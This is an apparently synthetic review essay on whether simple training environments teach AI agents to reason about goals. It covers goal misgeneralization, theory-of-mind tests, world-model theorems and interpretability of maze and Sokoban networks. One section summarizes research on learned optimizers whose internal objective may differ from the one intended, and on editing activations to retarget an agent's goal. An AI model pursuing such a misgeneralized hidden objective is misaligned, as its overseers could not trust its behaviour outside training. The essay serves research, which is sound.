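# Whether reasoning about goals can be learned from training in simple environments

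## What counts as reasoning about goals

Programs that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds become good at reaching goals, such as finding the exit of a maze or winning at cards. Reasoning about goals is a different ability. It means inferring, predicting, comparing or changing goals, one's own or somebody else's, rather than only pursuing them. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied parts of this ability for decades, mostly under the name theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Whether training in a simple world can teach such reasoning depends a good deal on which part of it one means.

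### A gridworld with two objects

Many of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a program through rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the setting as an agent interacting with an environment. The agent receives an observation, and its policy, the learned rule for choosing the next action, turns what it has observed into a move. The environment then changes and produces a new observation. A reward function attaches a number to each action in each situation, and training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total over an episode:

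V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where s_t is the situation at step t and a_t the action the agent takes there.

A gridworld is about the simplest case. In one example, a board of five by five squares has a red object on one square and a blue object on another. The agent can move up, down, left or right. The designer gives it one point for touching the blue object and none for touching the red one, and the episode ends when the agent touches either. At first the agent moves at random. The learning algorithm makes the moves that led to a reward more likely, and after enough episodes the agent walks straight to the blue object wherever it is.

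The word "goal" needs care here, because the designer wrote a reward function and the agent has a policy. Saying that the agent's goal is to collect blue objects means that it reliably collects them, including in situations that did not occur in training.

### Four abilities

The agent just described can reach a goal, but that is little evidence of which goal it has learned. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a five-by-five maze, then replaced it with a red line and a yellow gem. Trained agents typically reached an object in four steps, against 96 for an agent moving at random, so they were pursuing something. Most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem, though several had no preference. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line and others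 still chose the gem, although their training runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this variation to colour channels. Screens make yellow from red and green light, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. Agents that relied on different channels behaved alike as long as the line was yellow.

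Inferring another agent's goal is a separate ability. A second agent, the observer, might watch the collector in the red-and-blue world, starting out with the two objects as equally likely targets and assuming that a collector steps towards its own object four times in five. The collector then takes two steps that lead towards blue and away from red. The probability of those steps is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if its target is blue and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if its target is red. The observer should now put the probability of blue at 0.64 / 0.68, about 94%. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys many programs that do calculations of this sort, in which programmers supply the possible goals and the assumption of near-optimal behaviour by hand.

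A model can correctly predict what a partner will do and still fail to act on that prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves correctly, but it scored 0.97 points per round less than the best response would have, about the same shortfall as random play. A simple table-based learner fell short by 0.08 points per round.

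Newer models show the same split in a harder setting. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, placed language models in a simulated household where each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven frontier models completed any task in all three of its attempts, yet on average they scored 45.0% on questions about what their partners knew. This contrast somewhat overstates the gap, because three successes out of three is a strict standard and the task generator built the harder half mainly from examples that current models had failed. Per attempt, Gemini-Pro completed 6.7% of these tasks and passed the belief questions in 63.3%. On the standard half, it completed 39.2% but passed the questions in only 27.5%, so acting well does not guarantee a correct report about the partner either.

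To know its own goal, the collector would have to be able to predict before an episode which of two objects it will go for, including objects it has never encountered. The reward doesn't depend on such predictions, and the policy can only output four moves. In the yellow-line mazes, an agent with accurate self-knowledge would have known that it was tracking green light rather than lines, which the experimenters worked out only by training hundreds of agents.

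Judging or changing a goal is a still more demanding ability. An agent that had it could compare collecting blue with collecting red, conclude that red is the better goal, and then pursue it. Ordinary training often changes an agent's goals, but the learning algorithm makes the change from outside. If the designer starts rewarding red and trains the agent again, the agent will end up collecting red without having judged whether red is the better goal.

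An agent can have one of these abilities without having the next. A lone collector can do its task perfectly without being able to infer another agent's goals. An observer that predicts every collector on the board may have no access to its own policy, and accurate self-prediction would not by itself give an agent a standard for judging whether its goal is good.

### Two meanings of "higher-order"

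Psychologists and philosophers both speak of higher-order mental states, and they mean different things. In psychology the phrase refers to nesting. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) gives the rule: zero-order reasoning concerns facts about the world, and reasoning of order k+1 models somebody's reasoning of order k. Applied to goals, the first steps look like this:

- Zero order: the blue object is behind the wall.
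- First order: Ann wants the blue object.
- Second order: Ann thinks that Bob wants the blue object.
- Third order: Ann thinks that Bob thinks that Ann wants the blue object.

The order of an attribution is the number of nested mental states in it, not counting the mental state of whoever makes it. Authors do not always leave the reasoner out of their notation. Juneja and colleagues write "a knows that b knows" for a task in which agent a does the reasoning, but count it as first-order for that agent. Children usually manage first-order questions at around four and second-order ones one to three years later, according to *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017).

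A second-order desire, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is a desire about which desires to have or act on. For example, Ann wants the blue object but wishes she did not. Second-order desires and nested attributions can occur separately. An agent could follow third-order attributions in a negotiation and have no attitude to its own aims, while someone struggling to quit smoking has a second-order desire without thinking about anyone else's mind. High scores on "higher-order theory of mind" are therefore not evidence that a system can evaluate its goals.

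They are not always evidence of deep nesting either. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, consider a question such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four people watched the cake's last move and knew that the others were watching, that one event settles everything, and a reader can answer without separating the four layers. They define a question's effective order by taking each successive part of the chain (Amy; Amy on Ben; Amy on Ben on Carol; and so on), finding the latest event that settles it, and counting the distinct events:

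r = |{s₁, …, s_k}| ≤ k

where k is the number of people in the chain and s_j is the event that settles its first j links. In the cake example k is 4 and r is 1. The researchers then audited existing tests, among them the one from *HI-TOM* (2023), whose stories come with questions up to the fourth order. Of its 120 fourth-order questions, 2.5% needed four distinct events.

### Simple worlds, and where an ability comes from

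A simple environment is a training world with few kinds of object, short episodes and fully specified rules. Examples include gridworlds, small card games, matrix games (in which each player picks one of a few moves and a table gives the payoffs) and template stories (which a program generates by filling names and places into a fixed plot). The environment can be simple even when the agent is complex, as when a very large language model plays rock-paper-scissors. Some of the environment may also be hidden from the agent, such as the other player's hand in a card game.

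Simple environments have practical advantages for researchers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze cut a training run from about 40 hours of GPU time to about 40 minutes, which let them train more than a thousand agents. The best possible play is often easy to compute, so researchers can measure exactly how far an agent falls short of it. When experimenters script the other agent, they know its goal for certain. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, points out that true information about mental states is unavailable in realistic settings, so a learner there has to check its guesses against behaviour.

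The drawback of a small world is that many rules work equally well in it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained in a platform game where a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Agents made this mistake less if the coin had been placed randomly more often during training. The variety of training situations therefore matters as well as the size of the world.

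If an agent shows some skill at reasoning about goals, the skill may have come from the training, from the designer, or from earlier training on something else. Designers have long programmed agents to reason about others without training them to do so. In the recursive methods that Albrecht and Stone describe, agent A predicts agent B's move by simulating B, and the simulated B in turn simulates A, down to a depth that the programmer fixed in advance. At the deepest level, the program makes a crude assumption, such as that all moves are equally likely, and uses the result to predict the moves at the level above, and so on back to the top.

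Hybrid systems call for caution for the same reason. You and colleagues improved language models' scores on nested questions. They had the model turn a story into a list of who saw what and who knew about it, then used a fixed program to look up the answer. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 42% with ordinary written-out reasoning to 76% on fourth-order questions, and from 44% to 90% on fifth-order ones. The model reads the story, but a program that people wrote does the nested lookup.

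Language models add a further complication because pretraining has already exposed them to a large amount of human text, much of it about people who want things and misunderstand each other. A correct answer to a template story shows that a language model has some relevant ability, but not whether simple training could produce that ability. The change in the model's score from before the training to after it is more informative. That change can still mislead, since a short course of training may draw out a skill the model had already learned from the text.

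Training a network from scratch is a cleaner test, because the results can't be explained by text it learned from earlier. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained a small network only on stories with first-order questions about where a character believes an object to be. It reached nearly 100% on those. With three possible containers, where guessing gives 33%, it then scored between 56% and 79% on second-order questions and between 46% and 69% on third-order ones, depending on how complicated the story was. It is less clear that the network was doing nested reasoning. A network that treated every nested question as a first-order one would be right whenever the two answers coincide, and so could also beat chance. In the audit of Hi-ToM by You and colleagues, the correct answer to a second-order question matched a simpler answer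 two times in three. That audit did not cover Wang and Wang's stories, so we don't know how much of their result this explains.

### Three kinds of evidence

Behaviour is the most direct evidence of reasoning about goals, if the test includes cases where shortcuts fail. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers in training without the reasoning the task was meant to require. For example, an observer that always predicts the collector will go for the nearest object will do well on many boards, and only boards where the collector walks past that object reveal the shortcut.

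Arslan and colleagues used a version of this idea with children. In a common second-order story, a girl moves her brother's chocolate from a drawer to a toy box and does not notice him watching through the window. Children are asked where she thinks he will look, and the right answer is the drawer. A child could wrongly answer "the toy box" by reporting either the chocolate's real location or the brother's belief. In the modified version, their mother later moves the chocolate to the TV stand, so the two mistakes produce different answers. Among 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% of the answers were right. Of the wrong ones, 65% gave the brother's belief and 29% the real location, so most wrong answers did reflect reasoning about a belief, but it was the brother's belief rather than what the girl thought he believed.

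Scores can fall a long way when the known shortcuts are blocked. You et al. wrote new questions in which every layer depends on its own event, and the average accuracy of four frontier models, answering directly, fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth. People who could not reread the stories scored 6.7% at fourth order, against 41.7% on comparison questions that allowed a simpler route. Even these new questions show the main weakness of behavioural tests, which is that they exclude only the shortcuts somebody thought of. Two of the models did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth, and You et al. suggest this is because the deepest layer in their stories always falls on an early event, so a model that just names an early location may be right.

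Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether an agent explicitly models its partner's mind. Riemer and colleagues argue that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves. On their view, if an agent predicts its partner from a variable that is perfectly correlated with the partner's real considerations, the lack of an explicit model makes no practical difference. That seems right as long as the correlation holds. But a correlation that is perfect on a five-by-five board may well fail on a larger one, and the question here is whether training in simple environments carries over to harder tasks.

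To find out, researchers can look inside the network with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as the collector's goal, from the network's internal activity. The main weakness of probes is that information can be present without being used. The observer sees the collector's path, so a probe may derive the goal from traces of that path even if the observer's network never does. Researchers therefore also intervene, changing the activity from the pattern for "blue" to the pattern for "red" and checking whether the observer then acts as if the collector were after red. If it does, that is much stronger evidence than a probe alone provides, but it isn't conclusive. The edit may push the network into a state it never enters by itself, or it may change something that only correlates with the goal, such as the direction the collector is heading.

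Transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that differ from those used in training, is the most direct evidence of whether what a model learned applies elsewhere. But a score can rise for reasons unrelated to goals. Training may have taught a language model to follow the answer format or to work through long texts more carefully. The target test may also have shortcuts. When only 2.5% of a benchmark's fourth-order questions need four layers of reasoning, a model can improve a lot on them without getting better at fourth-order reasoning. A useful control is to train a second copy of the model for equally long on puzzles that contain no other agents. If that copy improves just as much, the goals in the training environment probably contributed little to the improvement.

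## When an environment rewards reasoning about goals

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. An agent will therefore learn to infer goals only if doing so earns more reward than following simpler rules, and only if training can produce this ability through small improvements. Simple calculations for a small game show that either condition can fail.

### What watching a partner is worth

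Suppose an agent and a partner each stand between a red object on the left and a blue one on the right. On each of the T steps in an episode, both choose an object at the same time, step towards it and return to the middle. The agent earns 1 point each time it chooses the same object as the partner. The partner wants red with probability p ≥ 1/2 and otherwise wants blue. Its preference stays the same for the whole episode, and the agent cannot see it.

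An agent that always chooses red matches a red-loving partner on every step and a blue-loving one never, so it earns pT on average. An agent that watches can guess red once, see what the partner does, and match it from then on, which earns p + (T − 1). The gain from watching is

p + (T − 1) − pT = (1 − p)(T − 1)

For a ten-step episode, the gain is 4.5 points when the two kinds of partner are equally common and 0.45 when 95% of partners want red. The gain is zero with a single fixed partner, because p is 1, and also when episodes last only one step, however varied the partners are. At p = 0.95, an agent that ignores its partner still scores 9.5 out of 10, so a designer who looked only at the score could easily believe that the agent had learned to cooperate.

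Any effort spent watching reduces the net gain. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in how people learn from others. Modelling another person takes mental effort, and it is worthwhile only if that person's behaviour is informative about one's own objectives. If watching lowered the score in the matching game by half a point per episode, it would be worthwhile at p = 0.5 but not at p = 0.95. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the benefit also depends on conditions in simulated evolution, where theory-of-mind strategies prevail provided that agents are boundedly rational and uncertain about higher future gains.

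Sometimes an agent can also ask its teammate a question. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the study of agents that must cooperate with teammates they have never met. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2021) presents a planner that decides when a question is worth the penalty for asking it. In the matching game, asking before the first step would earn the full T points, which is 1 − p more than watching. So the agent should give up at most 0.5 points for the answer when p = 0.5, and at most 0.05 points when p = 0.95.

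### Copying and inference

The watching agent may not represent goals, because a rule that repeats the partner's last move also earns p + (T − 1). Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the shortfall from the best reward available against a given partner. An agent that follows the copying rule has the same regret as one that infers the partner's preference.

*Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes a related distinction from animal research between imitation, which reproduces a demonstrator's actions, and emulation, which reproduces the results of those actions. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs a situation in which achieving the same result requires a different action from the demonstrator's.

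Adding a wall can make reasoning about goals score higher than copying. Suppose the partner now walks all the way to its object, while the agent, on its own open board, earns a point for each step on which it chooses the object the partner wants. An S-shaped wall around the partner makes the route to red start to the right and double back, while the route to blue starts to the left. Suppose also that the partner turns back towards its object on the fifth of ten steps and is equally likely to want either object. An agent that copies the partner's moves guesses on the first step, goes the wrong way on the next four and is right on the last five, so it averages 5.5 points. Always choosing red averages 5. An agent that sees the wall and infers that only a partner who wants red would start to the right guesses on the first step and is right on the other nine, so it averages 9.5.

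If the wall never moves, the agent still doesn't need to infer its partner's goal, because it can learn the fixed rule "if the partner steps right, choose red". Such a rule fails only if the wall moves between episodes, and even then the agent could memorise one rule per layout if there are only a handful.

A moving wall would not reward every part of theory of mind either. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) distinguishes action imitation, goal attribution and full theory of mind. Human infants show goal attribution in their first year, while full theory of mind develops later and becomes necessary when somebody acts on a false belief. If the experimenter swapped the red and blue objects without the partner seeing, the partner would head for where red used to be, and an observer that attributes goals but not beliefs would conclude that it wanted blue. Training without such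 swaps does not reward the agent for tracking what its partner believes.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Training may not produce reasoning about goals even when that reasoning would improve the score. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), is an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is competent across a very wide range of tasks. It distinguishes how far a general system would outperform narrow ones in a given training environment from how straightforward the path to a general system is. Training changes a network's weights a little at a time in the direction that improves its score, so it can stop at a narrow solution that no small change improves.

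Ngo's "easy paths hypothesis" is that in many environments, general systems do far better than narrow ones and are easy to reach through training. The "hard paths hypothesis" is that such environments are rare, even among complex collections of many tasks. If the second hypothesis is true, designers would have to add particular features, and Ngo mentions competition between agents, realistic simulation and certain kinds of human feedback as possible ones.

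The matching game has the same structure on a small scale. On the open board, inferring goals and copying are both optimal strategies, but copying is simpler. Once an agent copies perfectly, it can't earn more reward by inferring goals.

Ngo leaned towards hard paths, mainly because of the history of the field. People had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but training on each produced a system that was good at the game and little else. Large networks can also memorise even random feedback. Training scores a model on particular tasks, so there is no principled way to reward it for generalising to tasks outside its training. Techniques that discourage memorisation probably help, but Ngo was unsure how far they could turn a hard environment into an easy one.

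Humans became generally intelligent without anyone designing their environment for it. Ngo considered this weak evidence that design is unnecessary, because any beings able to raise the question must have come from an environment that happened to work. A thought experiment partly avoids this problem by imagining that another species had as many neurons as humans, without needing more energy or weighing more, and that its brain then evolved for a hundred million years. Ngo expected most species to gain narrow skills useful in their own surroundings but never to reach advanced mathematics. Ngo seems right that human evolution is weak evidence, but the prediction about other species is a guess, as Ngo's uncertainty about the conclusion suggests.

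Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator, and that researchers still had plenty of unsolved environments. The reply was that different environments might still bring much faster progress. A commenter called Steve raised GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that year, which had picked up many human-like concepts just from predicting text. Steve thought its architecture was holding it back more than its environment. Ngo was less sure about GPT-3's reasoning and found it plausible that text prediction alone would level off before producing much of it. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for an AI alignment newsletter, thought GPT-3 showed that designing a suitable environment might not be so hard, and Ngo agreed that it was "an update towards the environment not mattering as much as I thought".

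Language models have since become much better at reasoning, which is strong evidence that some practical environments can teach it. This is weaker evidence about simple environments, because human text is full of examples of people reasoning about one another and is very different from a gridworld. Later models were also trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, so their success doesn't show whether progress from prediction alone would have levelled off. Someone who believes in hard paths can reasonably reply that text is one of the rare environments with the right features.

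Ngo's later remarks are more useful for judging small worlds. In a 2021 note reproduced in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo argued that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum, because a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must start to understand them at a higher level of abstraction. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo added that memorised heuristics are enough in a narrow domain, but long time horizons, a wide range of environments or scarce data require something that can "get more out of less".

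If the red and blue objects never move on the five-by-five board, the partner can stand on 23 squares, and an agent can store the partner's usual next step from each. If the objects can be anywhere, there are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 arrangements, before adding any walls. The rule "the partner takes the shortest route to the object it wants" covers all of them. But 13,800 entries are not many for a modern network, so this much variety encourages a goal-based rule but doesn't require one.

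### The theorem that general agents contain world models

Some researchers have tried to prove what training must produce. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* describes this work as a search for "selection theorems", which state that agents selected by some criterion must have some property. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves one about agents that can pursue many goals.

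In the theorem, the environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states and at least two actions. The probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a, and these probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A goal is either one sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then the charging point", or several sequences joined by "or". Its depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's policy chooses actions for the goal it is given, without randomising.

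The agent need not be perfect. For every goal ψ of depth n or less, it only has to satisfy

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest achievable probability of ψ)

where δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues then show that anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

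For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Longer goals require a more accurate model because small errors add up over many steps.

The proof works by making the agent place bets. Suppose that pressing "up" on a slippery square succeeds with probability 0.7. The experimenter asks the agent to return to the square and press "up" ten times, and to use its first action to bet on either at most r successes or more than r. At r = 6, the chance of at most 6 successes is 35%, so a perfect agent bets on more than 6. At r = 7, the chance of at most 7 is 62%, so the agent switches its bet. The switch shows that the median number of successes is 7 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.7. The error bound allows for an imperfect agent switching somewhat early or late.

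The result depends on goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step, nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. Such an agent can take the action most likely to succeed without estimating how likely that is. In the matching game, watching also has no value when the episode is a single step.

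A test of the method used a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem therefore seems fairly robust, at least in a small world. It shows that the policy contains the information in the model, but it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan.

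### Partners with hidden goals

Richens and colleagues suggest that world models learned for simple goals could help explain how social cognition arises without any special social pressure. Those models would have to include other agents and represent them in terms of goals.

Suppose an agent's partner wears a badge in the colour of the object it wants, and the badge changes colour from time to time. The theorem implies that an agent that achieves enough long goals involving this partner must have information about where the partner will step next, given the badge. But the agent can read the partner's goal off the badge, so it doesn't need to infer it. The recovered model is also only a set of transition probabilities, so a table of the partner's habits would satisfy the theorem as well as any concept of wanting.

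Moving the wall changes those probabilities, so the theorem no longer applies, because it covers new goals in a single environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of what causes what. They also cite an earlier result that an observer can fully determine a reward function only by knowing the optimal policy in several environments. Varying the walls therefore both makes copying fail and provides the evidence that distinguishes one goal from another.

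Removing the badge breaks two assumptions. The agent no longer sees the full state, and if the partner's preference is fixed, no sequence of actions can turn a world where the partner wants red into one where the partner wants blue.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the first assumption and also allowed agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. The extension depends on stating goals in terms of the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, even an optimal agent need not know the hidden world. In training, "bring the partner what it wants" is a goal about a hidden fact, whereas "match its visible steps" concerns only what the agent can observe. A designer who scripts the partner knows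 the hidden fact and can reward either goal. Cifuentes still assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so the theorem does not cover a partner with a fixed preference.

A result about memory is closer to the matching game. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must act in several versions of an environment (domains) without being told which one it is in. A partner's fixed preference can serve as the domain. The paper proves that if two domains require different actions in the same visible situation, an agent that is close enough to optimal in both must have different memory contents in the two cases. Suppose a wrong choice costs 1 point, the agent always reaches that situation, and it falls at most 0.1 points short of the optimum in each domain. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, the two distributions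 of memory contents must differ by at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

The theorem defines the optimum as the score of an agent that knew the domain from the start, so it applies only if an agent can identify the domain without losing much reward. In the matching game, the agent has to make its first guess without any information about its partner, and it loses at least half a point against one of the two partners. That loss is already too large for the theorem to apply. The theorem would apply if the agent could watch one step before play began.

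Yamin and colleagues also tested agents in a gridworld where a corridor ends at a fork. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls were swapped. Agents without memory reached the correct end in 19% of episodes, worse than the 50% expected from choosing a branch at random, because the contradictory feedback kept them from settling on any choice. An agent that saw its last few positions and actions reached 88%, and agents with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, reached 75 to 78%. A recurrent agent that was told about the swap also reached only 78%, so memory may not explain the recurrent agents' remaining failures.

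When the agents first reached the fork, a probe could not detect from their internal activity whether the controls were swapped. After the agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, the probe was right 97 to 100% of the time. No agent can meet the theorem's condition when it first reaches the fork, because nothing in the corridor reveals the swap. The experiment therefore supports the general idea better than it supports the exact bound.

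Whether an environment rewards reasoning about goals depends on how much the memory has to contain. On the open board, remembering only that the partner went left last time is enough to tell the two kinds of partner apart, and the copier stores exactly that.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar conclusion for agents that do well only on average. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the partner will go left with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent that stores both histories identically can predict the partner's move with at most 50% accuracy on average, when 90% was possible. An agent that performs well on tasks that include bets whose odds differ between the two histories must therefore store them differently. Nayebi points out that no result of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish two situations if the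 tasks never test the difference between them.

The kind of bet also affects what an agent must learn. To always bet correctly on which object its partner wants, an agent only needs to know which is more likely, not whether the probability is 60% or 94%. Nayebi proves that, in general, even perfect answers to such bets are not enough to recover the underlying probabilities. They can be recovered if the agent must choose between a bet on the partner and lotteries with various known odds, because the point at which it switches shows how confident it is. An environment that rewards only the best guess may therefore produce an agent that guesses well but has no graded belief about its partner's goal.

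In all of these theorems, the agent receives its task as an input, like an instruction from a user, so none of them addresses the agent's knowledge of its own goal. The blue-collecting agent from the five-by-five board gets no such input. Its goal exists only in its trained weights, and collecting blue objects well does not show whether the network represents that goal.

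## How small trained agents represent their own goals

An agent that reliably collects blue objects might hold a description of its goal and use it to work out a route. Or it might have a large collection of habits that together produce the same behaviour, such as stepping up whenever a blue object is above it and no wall is in the way. If the network stores the goal in one place, further reasoning could use it, for instance by comparing it with another goal or replacing it. This would be much harder if the goal existed only as the combined effect of thousands of habits.

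### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the first possibility more precisely. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it. Learning algorithms are optimisers because they search for good network weights. If the resulting network also runs such a search, it is a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimizer".

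No one specifies the criterion such a network uses to search. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things would earn the same reward in those mazes. They would behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

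There were no clear examples in 2019, so the paper argues from theory about when learned optimisers would arise. Its main argument concerns variety. Suppose training has a budget of P bits of "optimisation power", where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies, and the environment contains N situations that each need a different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x). The rest of the budget goes into tuning habits and has to cover all N situations, so each situation gets

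(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose the training budget P is 1,000 bits, and 500 of them are needed to build a search that provides 10 bits in every situation. With 10 situations, habits alone provide 100 bits for each, while search plus habits built from the remaining 500 bits provides 60. With 1,000 situations, habits alone provide 1 bit for each, while the combination provides 10.5. Including search provides more bits per situation once there are more than 50 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it explains why they expected varied environments to favour search.

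They expected several other conditions to make learned search more likely. A bias towards simple solutions favours search, because a procedure for finding a way through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long one. A large network has room for a search algorithm, and memory lets it keep intermediate results. Tasks that involve predicting people might help too, since a network could reuse whatever machinery represents other people's pursuit of goals. Penalties on computing time should make learned search less likely, as should a search procedure that the designer has already built in. Training must also be able to reach a search algorithm in small steps, and half of one may receive no reward. Ngo's hard paths hypothesis describes the same difficulty.

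### A maze network with a movable target

The five-by-five board with one blue object meets few of these conditions. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a network trained in a somewhat richer world. The network had 3.5 million parameters and had learned to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner.

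In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner fork, a simple statistical model using three distances predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, while always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. One of those distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which helped to predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Walls make the straight-line distance irrelevant to the length of a route, so this looks more like a reflex triggered by nearby cheese than like planning.

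A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network used them, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

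The researchers also set just one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer to a high value, and the network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This gave them only partial control. Editing all 11 channels steered the network slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese steered it better still, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they had not found.

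Mini and colleagues describe these channels as a goal representation that one can retarget. A more modest reading is that the channels represent where the cheese is, and that editing them makes the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else. Another of their experiments supports this. They computed the difference in the network's activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the network seek cheese less, often as if it could not see the cheese, but adding it did not make the network seek cheese more. None of these edits changed the weights that make the network tend to approach cheese, and to prefer the corner when the cheese is far away.

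### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban comes closer to the conditions Hubinger and colleagues described. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have mostly studied a recurrent network called DRC, which does three rounds of internal computation before each move. Its designers gave it neither a planner nor a model of the rules.

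In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained a probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stored for that square, yet both did far better than probes trained on the raw board. The network had therefore computed information about its future moves that a simple classifier could not read from the board.

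When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate with further rounds of computation. In individual levels, the researchers could watch a plan grow forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and change when the obvious route turned out to be blocked.

To test whether the agent used these plans, researchers built 200 levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally took. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they made this edit in the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the edit worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. The same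 box edits worked less well in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

These levels were easy and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult standard levels and a more precise edit. The edit sent the box in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that avoided an obvious dead end. If they stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it. The probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

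The network had also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level, although every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle and improved faster than usual while it walked. Making it wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early circles.

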